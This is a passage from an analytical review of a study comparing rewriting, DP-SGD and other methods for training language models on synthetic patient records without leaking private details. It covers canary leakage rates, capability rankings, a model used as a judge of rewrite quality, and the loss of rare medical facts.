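| Plain rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 7.9 | 4.9 | 30% | 7% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 6.9 | 4.0 | 24% | 6% |
| Plain rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 5% | 1% |
| DP-SGD | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0% | 0% |
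| No fine-tuning | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0% | 0% |

Removing identifiers made almost no difference because drug names aren't identifiers, so the filter left them in place. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the filter protects names and addresses, but it does confirm with a trained model what Xin and colleagues found in the records themselves, that the remaining facts can still identify a patient. Goldfish also did poorly, which is unsurprising because the drug names are only a few tokens long.

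The measure probably makes plain rewriting look safer than it is. The rewritten records usually still contained the invented drug, but Zhao and colleagues tested the models with the beginning of the original record, whose layout the models had not seen in training. An attacker who guessed the new layout might recover the drug more often. They also asked each model directly about the named patient's medicine, a test that depends less on layout. But if privacy-aware rewriting changed the patient's name and accidentally kept the drug, both tests could miss the leak.

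More copies of a canary generally meant more leakage. After direct fine-tuning, Qwen had a 16 per cent chance of completing the record with the invented drug if the canary had appeared once, and 99 per cent if it had appeared 64 times. With identifier removal, the chances were 7 and 94 per cent, while with Goldfish the chance levelled off at between 30 and 40 per cent. For gpt-oss after direct fine-tuning, the chance was about one in 37,000 with one copy and 69 per cent with 64. Each number of copies was tested with different canaries, some harder to guess than others, so small differences from one number of copies to another mean little.

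DP-SGD kept the chance of Qwen completing a canary with the invented drug below one in 100 billion at every level of repetition, even though its epsilon of 8 covers a single record, not 64 copies of it. Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 did equally well for the typical canary but failed for a few. Among the 20 canaries that appeared 16 times, Qwen completed one with the invented drug 0.5 per cent of the time, while the next most exposed had a chance of about one in 100 billion. The rewriting model handled each copy separately, so it could have left the name in any of the 16. An average across the canaries would look reassuring even though a hospital would have exposed one patient.

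### Capability

Zhao and colleagues measured capability by how well the models predicted complete new records from Synthea and how well they predicted the last medicine in each record. They ranked the methods on each measure and averaged the ranks. Direct fine-tuning came first for both models, and the models without fine-tuning came last. Goldfish ranked high, DP-SGD ranked below most other trained methods, and rewriting was generally in between. Zhao and colleagues conclude that privacy-aware rewriting offers the best balance.

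The comparison is probably unfair to DP-SGD. All the methods made two passes through the data, but DP-SGD used batches of about 512 records and the others used batches of 4, so DP-SGD updated the model roughly 29 times and the others 3,670 times. Having so few updates could explain some of DP-SGD's low capability and perhaps some of its low leakage. The dataset of 7,340 records is also very small for private training. A hospital network with millions of notes might get a much better result.

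Privacy-aware rewriting ranked higher than plain rewriting on capability as well as privacy, even though it changes more facts. The layout of the rewritten records may explain the capability result. In an example that Zhao and colleagues print in full, GPT-5.5's plain rewrite is a prose summary, while its privacy-aware rewrite keeps the original order of name, address, problems and medicines. The test records use the same order, so a model that has learned it will predict them better, even if it has learned no more medicine.

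Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. Zhao and colleagues describe the gap in capability between direct fine-tuning and privacy-aware rewriting as small. This is encouraging for rewriting, but the gap may be small because records from one simulator are so alike that almost any method teaches a model to predict them.

### Stronger rewriting models and a model as judge

Stronger rewriting models generally improved privacy. Larger models usually protected the canaries better than smaller ones, and later versions of GPT-5 did better than earlier ones. Capability rose from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but not with every new version. Letting the rewriting model reason before answering usually helped, but more reasoning did not consistently help more.

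A stronger model is probably better at detecting unusual details. But these canaries may be especially easy to detect, because a model trained on thousands of real drug names can distinguish Mabsartinib from them. The eleven lost hives in Marta Keller's note are harder to detect, because the sentence about them uses only ordinary words.

Using GPT-5.5, the strongest rewriting model, also creates a legal problem, because a hospital would have to send its patients' records to OpenAI. That is itself processing of personal data and needs a legal basis. The hospital could instead run Qwen3.5-4B on its own computers, but the Qwen model trained on that model's privacy-aware rewrites still ranked the right drug first for 24 per cent of canaries, compared with 5 per cent when GPT-5.5 did the rewriting. Five of the six researchers work at OpenAI, which is a good reason for others to repeat the experiments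 with different rewriting models.

Two variations brought no clear benefit. Summarising each record and then expanding the summary into a new record produced models that were equally or less capable, and it did not reliably reduce leakage. Training once on five different rewrites was no better than training five times on one rewrite. In other experiments, varied wording helped models answer questions about facts, but Zhao and colleagues did not test that kind of recall for ordinary medical facts.

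They also tried to predict the results without training a model. They had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-sol, compare each original record with its rewrite and rate the rewrite's privacy and quality. The privacy ratings closely matched the measured leakage, with a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. The quality ratings had a correlation of −0.64 with capability, so rewrites with higher quality ratings tended to produce less capable models.

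A hospital could therefore use a judge to reject risky rewrites before training, but not to choose the most useful ones. The judge could still be right about quality despite the negative correlation. It may have given higher scores to well-written prose, while the capability measures give higher scores to text in the simulator's layout. A test with real medical questions would help show whether the judge or the capability measures were the better guide. Zhao and colleagues compared only rewrites by GPT models, so the 0.89 may not hold for other models.

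### Rare medical facts

The instruction to replace rare details can remove what a doctor would want a model to learn. One canary describes a 29-year-old woman who has had heart bypass surgery, which is very unusual at that age. GPT-5.5's privacy-aware rewrite made her 42 and replaced the surgery with a less invasive procedure to widen the arteries. These changes protect her privacy better, but a model learns less from the record because it now describes a more typical heart patient.

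Qwen3.5-4B also changed common facts it was supposed to leave unchanged. In the same woman's record, it turned a normal pregnancy into an ectopic one, which can be life-threatening, and replaced her heart disease with an irregular heartbeat.

Such losses would hardly change the capability measures. Suppose a rare disease takes up five tokens in one of 1,000 test records, each 500 tokens long. If a model's probability for each of those five tokens falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the average perplexity rises by only about 0.005 per cent. Synthea's records may also contain few such cases. *SYNRARE* (Truong and Röttger, 2026) extends Synthea to simulate patients with rare diseases, because methods for generating synthetic records often can't produce a group that differs from the majority by a chosen amount.

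Real notes are much more varied. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (Wu, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) examined a large set of discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records. More than half contained a medical term that appeared in no other note. In sections such as those on medicines and the course of the illness, over 96 per cent had a unique combination of terms. A rewriting model that followed its instruction literally would have to change something in nearly every note, and it can't identify what is rare in the hospital's collection when it is given one note at a time.

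### Evidence from real hospital notes

Tests of private synthetic notes based on real ones have given conflicting results. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) trained models to assign diagnosis codes to about 45,000 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the database. The F1 score combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1.

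| Training method | Epsilon 2 | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic notes | 0.220 | 0.228 | 0.222 |
| DP-SGD on real notes | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.304 |

Without privacy protection, the score was 0.521. A larger epsilon helped the model trained directly on real notes but not the one trained on synthetic notes. Dufour and Duncan suggest that the private generator lost rare diagnostic patterns and the variety of real medical language. But the model trained on synthetic notes also did worse on nearly all of the ten most common codes, so rare patterns can't be the whole explanation. They did not test notes from a non-private generator, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the noise and how much from using synthetic text at all.

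Wu and colleagues report a much better result. Their method divides a note into as many as six sections and has a privately trained model write each one from a list of medical terms. Models trained on these synthetic notes performed about as well as models trained on real ones. The terms guide the generator much more than a diagnosis code does, but they come from real patients, and protecting them with differential privacy is optional. Without that protection, the generator works from a real patient's list, which is often unique.

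Neither experiment is a good test of rare conditions. Dufour and Duncan used only the 50 most common diagnosis codes, and Wu and colleagues tested on just 204 notes. *Synthetic Clinical Notes for Rare ICD Codes* (2025) does focus on rare diagnoses, but its aim is to help models recognise them, not to protect patients. For a code that appears between one and nine times in the data, its method retrieves a real patient's discharge summary that contains the code. Differential privacy limits this kind of reliance on one patient.

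A hospital could instead keep the rare fact and change the details around it. For the 29-year-old woman, the rewriting model could keep her age and the bypass surgery but change her address, job, family history and everything else a neighbour might recognise. Doctors could list the diagnoses and combinations the model must not alter, then check a sample of the rewrites against the originals. Zhao and colleagues did not test an instruction like this. This approach would probably preserve more of the medical information, but it would protect patients less when the disease itself is rare enough to identify them.
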